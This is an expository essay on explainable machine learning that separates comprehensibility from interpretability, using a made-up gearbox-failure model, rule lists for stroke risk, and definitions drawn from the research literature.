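# Comprehensibility and interpretability: two criteria for explaining machine learning predictions to different audiences

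## Predictive models and the people who must have them explained

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Many of these programs are predictive models, which take a description of a case and estimate a fact that nobody has established yet, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a pump will break down. People who build a model, act on its estimates or answer for its safety usually want those estimates explained, and the field of explainable AI grew out of that need. Two criteria apply to what the field produces. Comprehensibility is how well a given audience understands a model's predictions from the way they are presented. Interpretability is how far the steps the model computes correspond to things that make sense in its domain.

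### From sensor readings to a prediction

In an invented example, a company has fitted its gearboxes with sensors, and a neural network uses the vibration and temperature data to predict whether each gearbox will fail within 30 days. Three people deal with the network: the developer who built it, a maintenance analyst who schedules repairs, and a safety engineer. Engineers do build systems of this kind. *Explainable Predictive Condition-based Maintenance of Naval-Propulsion Systems using Fuzzy Logic* (2026) describes a deep neural network, combined with if-then rules, that predicts the condition of ship components. The survey *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024) cites several studies of fault detection from vibration data and of failing bearings.

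The company's records form a table. Each row describes one gearbox on one day, and each column but one holds a feature, a measured property such as vibration speed or oil temperature. The remaining column holds the target, the fact to predict, which is whether that gearbox failed in the following 30 days. Molnar's *Terminology* describes the prediction as the model's guess at the target value given the features.

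Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write a predictive model as a function b that maps a record x with m features to a predicted value ŷ, so that b(x) = ŷ. In training, a separate procedure called the learner takes n past records with known outcomes and returns b. Developers then run b on records kept out of training and count how often ŷ matches the actual outcome. This count gives an accuracy score, which does not show how b arrived at its predictions.

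Training determines the model's parameters, the numbers inside b. In a neural network, most of them are weights. The network consists of layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Suppose a unit receives a vibration value of 2 and a temperature value of 1, both on a standardised scale, and training has set its weights to 0.8 and 0.3 and its constant to −1.5. The sum is 1.6 + 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.4. A common non-linear function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. With this function, the unit passes on 0.4, which is called an internal activation. After training, the parameters are the same for every gearbox, but the activations change with each record.

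### Why a small tree can be read and a network cannot

A decision tree also maps features to a prediction, but through a branching series of tests. A small one for the gearboxes might start by testing whether vibration exceeds 7 millimetres per second. If it does not, the prediction is "no failure". If it does, the next test is whether the oil is hotter than 85 °C. If so, the prediction is "failure"; if not, a last test checks whether vibration has risen for more than a week. The whole model has three tests and four end points, so a mechanic could work through it with a pencil and object to any step. Guidotti and colleagues point out that every path from the top of such a tree to an end point amounts to an if-then rule.

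A modest neural network with 200 features, two layers of 100 units each and a single output has 30,301 parameters: 20,100 leading into the first layer, 10,100 into the second and 101 into the output. The developer can print all of them. But Molnar's *Methods Overview* notes that a single prediction from a network can take millions of multiplications, depending on its design, and that people cannot follow the exact path from input to output. Researchers call a model opaque, or a black box, either when its owner keeps the calculations secret or when the calculations are open but nobody understands them. The gearbox network is opaque in the second sense.

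The network's size is only part of the problem. Each test in the small tree uses a quantity with a name and a unit, such as oil temperature, and the mechanic already knows what hot oil can mean. The activation of 0.4 has no name or unit, and the second layer combines a hundred numbers like it into a hundred more. Even a mechanic who traced all the arithmetic correctly would find nothing to compare with what they know about gears.

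Decision trees can also be hard to interpret. Guidotti and colleagues note that paths are much harder to read in very deep trees. Molnar uses "entirely interpretable" to mean that a person can understand the complete model, and he would apply the label only to very short trees and very sparse linear models, if to anything.

### One prediction or the whole model

A tree twenty tests deep can have 2^20 end points, a little over a million, which is too many for anyone to read. But any single gearbox follows only one path through the tree, with at most twenty conditions, and an engineer can read those in a few minutes. That path is a local explanation, an account of why the model gave this prediction for this case. A global explanation covers the whole model, and Guidotti and colleagues require that a person be able to follow the entire reasoning that leads to every possible outcome.

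Many methods called "global" explain much less than that. Molnar uses the word for methods that describe a model's average behaviour over a dataset. One of them, permutation feature importance, shuffles the values in one column, say oil temperature, and measures how much the model's error grows. A large increase shows that the model relies on temperature across the fleet, but not why gearbox 14 set off an alarm this morning. A feature that hardly matters on average may still have decided that case. Conversely, a clear reason for one alarm is weak evidence about what causes other alarms.

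Explanations also differ in where they come from. With the small tree, the path a person reads is the calculation that produced the prediction. A neural network has no such readable path, so developers usually use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, describe two well-known procedures. LIME fits a simple linear model that approximates the complicated model near a single case. SHAP divides credit for a prediction among the features, using a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Applied to the gearbox network, either could produce a short chart in which vibration raises the estimate a lot and temperature raises it a little.

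Such a chart is pleasant to read, but it may be wrong about the network. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach warn that post-hoc explanations may or may not reflect a model's true behaviour, and see them as closer to justifications than to causal accounts. Where the explanation is itself a simpler model, c, Guidotti and colleagues measure its fidelity by how often c(x) equals b(x). This check is useful but incomplete, because two models can agree on every record tested and still reach their predictions in different ways. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* starts from the finding that different post-hoc methods systematically disagree about the same prediction from the same model. Some of the methods may be mistaken, but they may also be measuring different things because, as Molnar notes, each has its own definition of importance.

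Wortman Vaughan and Wallach dispute the common view that simple models, which people can read directly, are less accurate as a general rule. They cite evidence that simple models come close to complex ones in accuracy on many tasks, including some in healthcare and criminal justice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but add that nobody knows how to build readable versions of many modern models, including large language models, which often leaves post-hoc methods as the only tools. A readable model may or may not work well enough for vibration data. The gearbox developer should find out by first training a small tree or a linear model and comparing its score with that of a more complex model.

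The two kinds of explanation can overlap. A linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Molnar points out that subtracting a feature's average contribution from its contribution to a particular prediction gives a Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP computes for opaque models. The sum of these values restates the regression's own arithmetic, but for an opaque model such as a neural network it is an external summary of a calculation with a different structure.

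### Three people, three questions

The gearbox developer wants to know what is wrong with the model. A good accuracy score does not rule out a flaw, because a model can score well by relying on accidental clues in the data. Molnar's *Introduction* to his book on the subject lists an audio model that detected whales from artefacts in the sound files and an image model that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Neither flaw lowered the score on the test data, because the test data contained the same clues.

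Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell the best-known case. In the 1990s researchers tested several models for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. One model was a set of plain rules, and the researchers saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. There they received excellent treatment and tended to recover, and the model's data included those recoveries. A model built on that data could have kept the most vulnerable patients out of hospital. The researchers caught the error because they could read the rules. The gearbox network might contain a similar error. If technicians fit an extra sensor to machines they already distrust, the sensor's presence alone would predict failure.

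The maintenance analyst has the narrower task of deciding whether to act on a particular prediction. Stopping a gearbox interrupts production, but the gearbox may fail if the analyst ignores a correct warning. The analyst cannot retrain the network and has little use for an explanation of its layers. *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (2024), a study of predictive maintenance in public transport, notes that someone in this position needs an explanation to identify the faulty component, because the repair plan depends on it. If an alarm names the output shaft bearing, the analyst can issue a work order, but if it gives only a probability, the analyst still has to find out what to repair.

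The safety engineer asks what could make the model fail, and how anyone would know. Today's alarm matters less here than cases missing from the records, such as a sensor that has worked loose, a new lubricant, or a gearbox from another manufacturer. The engineer cannot take high confidence as proof that the network can handle a given kind of input, because its confidence may not drop on unfamiliar data. Guidotti and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks classified images with 99.99% confidence even though the images looked like nothing at all to people. Researchers constructed those images on purpose, so the experiments do not show how often a vibration network would make such errors in service.

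An explanation that suits one of these people may be useless to another. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a developer may want to change parameters or training data, while a domain expert may want to impose a constraint but lack the authority to retrain the model. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 52.9% aimed to debug, 58.8% aimed to raise trust, and 44.1% reported difficulty explaining the results to end users. The sample is small, and people who like these methods were probably more likely to respond. Still, the last figure fits a familiar situation in which a developer picks a method for debugging and then passes its output to an analyst who had a different question.

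### A field without a settled vocabulary

Another obstacle for people who turn to the research literature for help is that researchers use their main terms in different ways. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, tried to measure this inconsistency. They collected conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in four areas: language processing (ACL), neural networks (NIPS), computer vision (ICCV and ECCV) and cognitive science (COGSCI). They searched the texts for fragments such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh", and adjusted the counts so that years and conferences were comparable. They then identified words that appeared unusually often within a window of 20 words around each mention.

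Cognitive scientists used the vocabulary of explanation far more than researchers in the other fields, as one would expect in a discipline that tries to explain the mind. The words that appeared near it in their papers included "participant", "task" and "effect". Language researchers wrote about explanation alongside "features", "examples" and "words", which Doran and colleagues think may mean that they explained decisions by pointing to examples and relevant features. In neural network papers, the nearby words concerned methods, algorithms and results, which suggests more interest in how a system turns inputs into outputs. Computer vision papers fell in between. Doran and colleagues concluded that researchers sometimes wanted to know how a system works and at other times how a particular input led to its output.

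Word counts are a coarse measure, since a search for "explain" also catches "as we explain below" and the statistician's "explained variance". The counts for the three word families also followed similar patterns, so the frequencies alone do not separate interpretation from comprehension. That distinction depends on how Doran and colleagues read the word clouds. The analysis suggests that research communities meant different things by explanation, as does later work.

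Guidotti and colleagues say they use "interpretability" and "comprehensibility" to mean the same property. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, and seven treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, and ten connected interpretability with its inner workings. But Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, list a published definition by Broniatowski that reverses this association, with explanation describing the mechanism and interpretation relating an output to the user's goals. So two engineers could agree that a gearbox model must be "interpretable" and still ask for different work.

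The terminology remains unsettled. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) offers a glossary for its own use and does not attempt consensus, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. These percentages are approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of the 25 paper-and-question pairs checked.

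## What comprehensibility and interpretability mean

Usage of both terms is unsettled, so calling a model "comprehensible" or "interpretable" without further detail leaves out most of what would make the claim true or false. Both properties are matters of degree. Comprehensibility is how well an audience understands a model's predictions, and it depends on the model, the presentation, the audience and the task. Interpretability is how well the steps a model computes match its domain. It depends on the model, the level of detail and the domain vocabulary, meaning the things, properties and relations that specialists in the field reason with.

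### The same alarm for different readers

Suppose the gearbox network predicts a 78% chance that gearbox 14 will fail within 30 days, and two screens present this same prediction. One shows the percentage above a list of 200 contributions, each labelled with a sensor code. The other shows a short message: "Failure likely within 30 days. Main reason: rising vibration at the output shaft bearing." The maintenance analyst can't use the list but can write a work order from the message. The developer, who suspects that someone has swapped two sensor cables, needs the list because the mistake would show up there as an odd entry.

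The task matters even when the audience stays the same. If two gearboxes trigger alarms and the plant has only one repair crew, the analyst must decide which machine to stop first. The sentence that was enough for the work order does not help with that choice.

An explanation can also be plausible, meaning that it seems convincing, without being understood. An analyst may like the sentence and still be unable to say whether the alarm would stop if the vibration fell. For this reason, researchers who measure comprehensibility usually give people a task that requires them to use the explanation. The definition also doesn't specify how faithful the explanation must be, meaning how closely it must match what the model computes.

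### One calculation at three levels

Interpretability concerns the calculation itself. Suppose some of the network's 200 features record how strongly the gearbox vibrates at particular frequencies. One unit in the first layer has weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 on the readings at 90, 180 and 270 hertz (cycles per second), weights of almost zero on all other features, and a constant of −0.8. For gearbox 14 the three standardised readings are 2, 1.5 and 1, so the unit outputs 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 1.3. For an ordinary gearbox, with readings near zero, the sum is about −0.8, and because it is negative the unit outputs zero.

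An engineer could describe this computation in three ways. At the finest level, the unit multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up. One level higher, it detects a vibration pattern, a peak at 90 hertz with echoes at multiples of that frequency. Higher still, it registers a sign of bearing wear. The last step relies on some geometry. Whenever a ball in the bearing rolls over a pit in the fixed outer ring, it causes a small jolt. For a simple bearing, the number of jolts per second is

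f = (n / 2) × s × (1 − d / D),

where n is the number of balls, s is the number of shaft turns per second, d is the diameter of a ball, and D is the diameter of the circle along which the balls' centres travel. With nine balls, 25 turns per second and a ratio d/D of 0.2, f is 4.5 × 25 × 0.8 = 90.

A description is at a domain-relevant level when it uses the objects and relations that specialists in the field reason about. Maintenance specialists reason about worn rings, shaft speeds and vibration peaks, not weights, so only the two higher-level descriptions qualify here. For an engineer who designs computer chips, whose domain is arithmetic hardware, the multiplied numbers would be the relevant level.

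Each step up adds a claim that could be wrong. Anyone with the code can confirm the arithmetic. To call the unit a pattern detector, the developer must also know that it does not respond to other patterns. The description in terms of wear can be wrong even when the other two are right. If the plant runs the shaft at 30 turns per second, jolts from a pitted ring arrive at 108 hertz and the unit does not detect them. If a pump beside the gearbox vibrates at 90 hertz, the unit responds to the pump. If the second layer gives the unit's output a weight of zero, the unit does not affect the predictions, even if it tracks wear perfectly.

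Any network meets the criterion trivially if the level of description is very coarse. Every network trained on this data "estimates the risk of failure from sensor readings", and every mechanic understands that phrase, but it describes the whole calculation as a single step. So anyone who claims a network is interpretable has to specify a level of description fine enough to separate the steps that matter.

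A relation can make sense in a domain and still be false. The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death was medically wrong, but doctors often reason about conditions that change a patient's risk, so they could understand the rule and object to it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) describes a hypothetical weather model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply this model, but no relation in meteorology connects temperature with whether a date is odd or even, so a forecaster would not know how to make sense of it.

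### Michalski, Michie and Gleicher

In 1983 Ryszard Michalski, who worked on programs that learn rules from examples, published what researchers now call the comprehensibility postulate. He wanted the results of machine learning to be symbolic descriptions, similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce from the same observations. A person should be able to understand each component as a single "chunk" of information and express it directly in natural language. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) quote the postulate at length in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

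Michalski's postulate combines the two criteria. Similarity to an expert's description mostly concerns domain vocabulary, while chunks and natural language concern the reader. Michalski had little reason to separate them, because in a rule-learning program the person reads the same rule that the computer executes. A post-hoc chart of a neural network is separate from the network's computation, so an explanation can meet one criterion without meeting the other.

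Michalski considered the postulate crucial, according to Fürnkranz and colleagues, but later researchers rarely did more about it than prefer simple models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues attribute this to comprehensibility being hard to quantify and a model's complexity being a convenient stand-in. Complexity is a doubtful stand-in, though, and Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani's objection in 2000 that no study had shown people to find smaller models more comprehensible. Size is an even worse guide to interpretability, since the odd-and-even weather model is about as small as a model can be.

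Donald Michie, a British artificial intelligence researcher, put the reader at the centre. In 1988 he distinguished three grades of machine learning:

- Weak learning means that a program predicts better as it receives more data.
- Strong learning means that it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- Ultra-strong learning means that it can also teach a person what it has learned, so that the person then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data.

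The gearbox network is a weak learner if its error falls when the company adds another year of records. A program that printed its rules would be a strong learner, even if it printed 4,000 of them in sensor codes that no mechanic could follow. It would be an ultra-strong learner only if mechanics who studied its rules judged new gearboxes more accurately than mechanics who studied the raw records.

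Ultra-strong learning therefore measures comprehensibility by how well a particular audience performs a task after the program teaches them, rather than by opinions about readability. It does not require the audience to understand the domain. If a faulty production batch happened to have odd serial numbers, a program could teach mechanics to suspect odd serial numbers, and they would outperform their colleagues without learning anything about gears. In the 1990s, the usual definitions of machine learning kept predictive accuracy but dropped comprehensibility, which was harder to measure.

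*A Framework for Considering Comprehensibility in Modeling* (Gleicher, 2016) widened the idea again. It defined comprehensibility as the ability of stakeholders to understand relevant aspects of the modelling process, and organised the subject around five questions: who is trying to comprehend, why, where in the process, how others can help them, and how to measure the result. The "who" and "why" correspond to an audience and a task, and a presentation is one way to help. The "where" extends comprehensibility beyond predictions to steps such as collecting data and choosing a model. This is a clear advantage in the pneumonia case, where the error made sense only to someone who knew how hospitals had treated the patients in the data. But a definition this broad can also hide a failure. A plant manager might understand exactly how the company collected its vibration records but not what an alarm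 means. The narrower definition, which covers only predictions, would expose that gap.

### The four system types of Doran and colleagues

Doran and colleagues used word counts to show differences between research communities, and in the same paper they divided systems into four types. The first type, opaque systems, are black boxes in either of the senses already described.

In an interpretable system, the user can see, study and understand how the system mathematically maps inputs to outputs. With a regression, the user can compare the weights to see which features count for more. With a linear classifier, the user can see where a case lies relative to the boundary between classes. Doran and colleagues doubt that most users could do anything similar with a deep neural network.

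A comprehensible system accompanies its output with symbols, usually words or pictures, that let the user relate properties of the input to the result. In one example, the symbols name objects in an image, and the user supplies the knowledge that factories often contain such objects. Because the user has to make the connection, this kind of comprehensibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how easy the connection is to make, and some users will accept looser connections than others. The mechanism that emits the symbols can remain opaque.

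Doran and colleagues compare both types to the ways a doctor explains a diagnosis. The doctor tells a patient the main test findings without explaining how the tests work. With a colleague, the doctor can explain in technical terms how the symptoms and results lead to the diagnosis. The comparison also explains why they do not require explanations to be complete. A doctor may have good reason to simplify, or to leave out worrying details that do not affect the treatment.

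Doran and colleagues' definition of "interpretable" places fewer requirements on a model's content than interpretability in the domain sense does. Suppose a sensor supplier compresses all the gearbox readings into twelve indices, q1 to q12, and does not disclose what they measure. The developer trains a regression whose formula begins 0.8 × q1 − 0.5 × q2. The regression is interpretable by their definition, because the developer can inspect every weight, rank the indices and recompute any prediction by hand. But a mechanic cannot connect q1 with a bearing, an oil pump or anything else in the gearbox. At the level of maintenance, the model's interpretability is close to zero until someone finds out what the indices mean. Their definition is more demanding about the user, who must be able to follow the mathematics.

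They thought that even a system of both types would leave the hardest work, explaining the prediction, to the user. Two analysts with different backgrounds can infer different reasons for the same prediction from the same symbols. In a "truly explainable" system, their fourth type, a reasoning engine would combine the symbols with a knowledge base about the domain to derive an explanation that needed no further human processing.

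For gearbox 14, the symbols might be "peak at 90 hertz" and "hot oil". The knowledge base might state that a pitted outer ring produces such a peak and that a worn bearing heats the oil, and the engine would conclude that the bearing is worn. The analyst might be satisfied with this argument, but the network could have predicted failure for a different reason, such as the presence of an extra sensor, which technicians fit to machines they distrust. Unless someone checks that the peak and the hot oil drove the prediction, the engine has explained only why the gearbox might fail, not why the network predicted that it would.

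### Five other uses of "interpretability"

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who reviewed about 400 contributions to the field, object to the loose use of "interpretability" but use it in two senses themselves. They first describe it as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer, and then as the ability to explain or provide meaning in understandable terms. A post-hoc chart could make the gearbox network interpretable in the second sense without changing how interpretable it is in the first. They define explainability more consistently, as the details and reasons a model produces to make its functioning clear to a certain audience, which is close to comprehensibility.

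Fürnkranz and colleagues divide interpretability into three aspects. The syntactic aspect, or comprehensibility, is whether users can follow a model well enough to apply it, and they compare models by counting the mistakes users make. The epistemic aspect, or justifiability, is whether the model agrees with what the user already knows, and they measure it by counting the constraints the model violates. For a gearbox model, one constraint might be that stronger vibration must never lower the estimated risk. The pragmatic aspect is whether the model serves its purpose. A model that predicts tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to follow and fits experience, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of a weather forecast.

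The epistemic aspect is closest to the domain sense of interpretability, but the two differ when a model is right and the specialists are wrong. If the gearbox network learned a real early sign of wear that contradicted what mechanics believed, it would become less justifiable, even if a mechanic could state the new relation in familiar terms and test it. Counting violations also works badly for the regression on q1 to q12, which may violate no constraints only because nobody has any expectations about the indices.

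*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. The paper argues that neural networks already have explanations, because anyone with the weights, the input values and the rule for choosing the most probable class can deduce a network's output, and a long deduction is still an explanation. Philosophers who hold that an explanation must produce understanding would disagree. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding varies from person to person, so an engineer may understand a deduction that means nothing to a radiologist, even though the deduction is the same for both.

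One of the paper's examples concerns a network that classifies breast tissue. An explanation of its output mentions a variable v, which the reader does not understand. An investigator establishes that v stands for radiologically white tissue and replaces the letter with those words throughout. The new explanation uses the vocabulary of radiology, but the paper's definition does not require that. A developer might find a diagram of the network's layers easier to understand. The paper also allows interpretations that only approximate the original explanation or cover a single case.

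In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST IR 8367), Broniatowski (2021) starts from the person who has to make a decision. According to the psychological research he draws on, people store information both in exact detail and as a "gist", a simple representation of what it means to them. A beachgoer who sees a forecast of about a 6% chance of rain may keep only the gist that it is essentially not going to rain.

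Broniatowski distinguishes interpretation, which concerns the user's goals, from explanation, which concerns the mechanism. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, for example, the explanation might be that the car's program detected irregularities in the fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. That meaning would be just as clear if nobody could follow the program, so Broniatowski's use of "interpretation" is much closer to comprehensibility. Broniatowski also insists that whether a result is interpretable depends on the user, which is not explicit in the domain sense.

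He also quotes a definition by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that does mention the domain. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its builders have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or obeys structural knowledge of the domain, such as causal or physical constraints. The second condition is close to the domain sense, but a model can meet the definition by being useful alone.

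Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and call it "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether its constant has the measured value or an invented one, because the form of the equation stays the same. They use "explainability" for the next step, in which a scientist maps the interpreted model onto knowledge of the field, and this is the closest match to interpretability in the domain sense. Their examples include formulas for the density of dark matter halos, the vast clumps of unseen matter around galaxies. Astrophysicists know how each parameter changes the curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape.

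The two steps must happen in this order, since nobody can match part of a network to bearing wear before finding the part. But form and content are hard to separate. Gambhir and colleagues treat naming Newton's constant "the strength of gravity" as part of interpretation, although the name already has physical content. They also include access, documentation and reproducibility in interpretability. By that definition, the gearbox network would become less interpretable if its owner made the code secret, even though its calculations stayed the same. That change is better described as a loss of transparency, which means access to a model's parts and calculations, whether or not anyone understands them.

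| Usage | What "interpretability" means | Nearest criterion | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | How far a model makes sense to an observer, or the ability to explain it | A mixture of both | Room for readable models and for added explanations | The same network can pass on one meaning and fail on the other |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | Ease of use, agreement with prior knowledge, and fitness for purpose | Comprehensibility for the first aspect, interpretability for the second | A reader can follow a model without having to agree with it | Correct but surprising findings count against a model |
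| Erasmus and colleagues | The possibility of turning an explanation into a more understandable one | Comprehensibility | Complexity counts against understanding, not against the existence of an explanation | The new explanation need not use the domain's terms |
| Broniatowski | What an output means for a user's goals and the system's purpose | Comprehensibility | A direct link to the decision | No information about the internal steps |
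| Gambhir and colleagues | How well a person can understand or approximate a model's structure | Neither; their "explainability" is closest to interpretability | Comparisons of form across different fields | A model can pass even if its quantities mean nothing in the field |

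## Whether a model can meet one criterion and fail the other

A model can meet both criteria, only one, or neither, and the table gives an example of each combination. The table uses yes or no for each criterion, although both are matters of degree. Each answer on comprehensibility applies only to the audience named in that cell.

| | The steps make sense in the domain | The steps do not make sense in the domain |
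|---|---|---|
| The audience understands the predictions | A seven-line list of rules for estimating the risk of stroke, read by doctors | An image classifier that detects snow, with a caption about the wolf's muzzle and fur, read by the public |
| The audience does not understand the predictions | A tree with a million end points that tests familiar quantities, read by a safety engineer who must check all of it | A three-term formula whose inputs are nameless numbers from another network, read by maintenance analysts |

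### A list of rules and a caption

The stroke list comes from Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*. They had the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, of whom 1,786 had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. Their learning procedure chose from more than 4,000 medications, conditions and other features. In one of the resulting lists, a doctor starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits the patient:

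1. Paralysis of one side of the body and age over 60: 58.9% risk of stroke
2. Cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke): 47.8%
3. Transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"): 23.8%
4. Narrowed or blocked carotid artery without tissue death: 15.8%
5. Altered state of consciousness and age over 60: 16.0%
6. Age 70 or under: 4.6%
7. Everyone else: 8.7%

For a 72-year-old who has had a mini-stroke and has a narrowed carotid artery, the third line applies and the fourth is not used. The order makes medical sense because, as Letham and colleagues point out, the list begins with signs of past strokes, from most to least severe, and the later lines include age and vascular disease, which are known risk factors.

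The evidence that doctors would understand the list is weaker. The stroke experiments measured accuracy and computing time, and the list is considered readable because it is about as complex as risk scores that doctors already use. A doctor could easily misremember the 23.8% as "the risk after a mini-stroke". It applies only to patients who did not fit an earlier line, so the doctor would underestimate the risk for anyone who also has a cerebrovascular disorder. Fürnkranz and colleagues would look for such errors by having people apply the model to new, randomly drawn cases.

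The wolf classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Suppose a separate program adds the caption "This is a wolf because it has a long muzzle and grey fur." Anyone can understand this sentence and compare it with the photograph, but the classifier never used the muzzle or the fur. It relied on the snow, and zoologists don't identify an animal by the ground it stands on.

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, measured how far an explanation's clarity and faithfulness can differ. They compared a captioning program with their own method, which writes explanations from the most influential units of a neural network. Ten people, half of them published researchers in explainable AI, rated the captions 4.32 out of 5 for ease of understanding and the new method's explanations 3.71. In another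 test, annotators read an explanation and then chose up to five units from a labelled list as the most influential. When the researchers switched those units off, the predicted category changed in 20% of cases for readers of the captions and 66% for readers of the new explanations. The captions were therefore easier to understand but gave people little idea of what the network had used. They weren't plausible either, scoring only 2.08 for being convincing.

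It is debatable whether someone who understands a false caption has understood the prediction. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes an account of how a model reached its output from a justification, which relates the output to visible evidence. The paper's system generates justifications, for example that a bird is a western grebe because it has red eyes, partly because these may be more useful to non-experts. A birdwatcher can learn from that sentence why the answer is right, even if the network relied on other features. But the sentence must at least be true of the picture, and *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (2017) criticises earlier systems for not checking that the features they mentioned were in the image.

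A model can be comprehensible without being interpretable even when the explanation it comes with is true. Suppose the developer lowers the vibration reading for gearbox 14 from 9 to 6 millimetres per second, changes nothing else, and runs the network again, and the alarm stops. An analyst who learns this knows something true and useful about the prediction, but the network could still have produced the prediction through units that correspond to nothing in a gearbox.

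### A million end points and three coefficients

Both cases in the table's bottom row are based on examples in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023). One is an overwhelmingly large decision tree. Suppose the gearbox company owns 400 types of gearbox. Its tree first tests the type, then the shaft speed and the lubricant, and finally compares vibration and oil temperature with the limits for that combination. A mechanic would recognise every test and know why it was there. But a safety engineer who had to make sure that no branch ignored overheating could not do so by reading the tree's million end points.

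An interpretable decision tree needs both familiar features and relations that make sense. A tree that had fitted chance patterns in the records might test whether vibration lies between 7.31 and 7.33 millimetres per second, and no mechanic could give a reason for using that range.

Whether a tree is comprehensible can also depend on the task. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a tree may grow much faster than any single path through it, and an analyst with one alarm needs only one path. Even so, someone who gets each test right 98% of the time will complete three tests without a mistake in 94% of cases, but twenty in only 67%. A computer can follow the path instead and print the result. Sokol and Vogt also suggest extracting short rules from the tree, or comparing two neighbouring end points to find a change that would alter the prediction. With such help,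 the tree might be quite comprehensible one alarm at a time.

When Letham and colleagues averaged the predictions of many rule lists, the model ranked a patient who had a stroke above one who did not in about 77.5% of pairs, up from 75.6% for a single list. Every rule still referred to familiar conditions and ages, but they no longer considered the model interpretable, by which they meant that it was too large for a person to read.

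Sokol and Vogt's other example is a sparse linear model, one with few terms, that uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers with which a neural network summarises an input, and the individual numbers usually have no known meaning. Suppose a network condenses each vibration recording into 512 numbers, and the developer builds a model that uses three of them:

score = 1.2 × e17 − 0.7 × e203 + 0.4 × e388

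If the values for gearbox 14 are 1.5, −1 and 0.5, the score is 1.8 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.7, which is above an alarm threshold of 2. Like the regression on the supplier's indices q1 to q12, the formula is transparent but means nothing to a mechanic, and the analyst still doesn't know what to repair.

A chart of the three contributions would not help, because explanations are expressed in terms of the model's features, as *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) points out. Lipton rejects the general claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, because a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to perform as well, while a network tends to work on raw or lightly processed inputs that people understand.

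The formula would score very well if researchers counted only the mistakes people made in applying it, since three multiplications are hard to get wrong. That count suits an audience that has to reproduce the model's output, but not the analyst, who has to find the faulty part.

### The argument premise by premise

These cases show that all four combinations are possible. A more general argument explains why neither criterion guarantees the other:

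1. Comprehensibility depends on what an audience understands from the presentation of a prediction.
2. Models that compute different things can have the same presentation.
3. So an audience can understand the presentation without the model computing what it describes, or anything else that makes sense in the domain.
4. Interpretability depends on whether the model's steps correspond to things and relations in the domain.
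5. Each step can correspond to something in the domain while the steps together are too many for the audience, or reach it in a form it can't use.
6. So a model's steps can make sense without anyone being able to follow its predictions.

The second premise looks weak for models that people read directly. Someone who reads the stroke list sees the actual calculation, so there is no separate presentation that could be false. But a reader can see a calculation without finding sense in it, as with the odd-and-even weather model. The conclusion in the third line therefore holds even when the explanation is completely faithful.

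Interpretability depends partly on human understanding, because a domain vocabulary belongs to people. If no specialist could make sense of any step, the model would not be interpretable. But interpretability is still separate from the audience's understanding, because the criterion only requires specialists to recognise the steps at the chosen level of detail. The audience need not be those specialists, and no one person has to keep track of all the steps. A patient, for example, may be lost in a stroke list that a neurologist finds obvious.

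The two properties are logically independent, but they may still often occur together. A short model in familiar terms has a good chance of meeting both criteria, and replacing embeddings with named measurements may improve a model on both.

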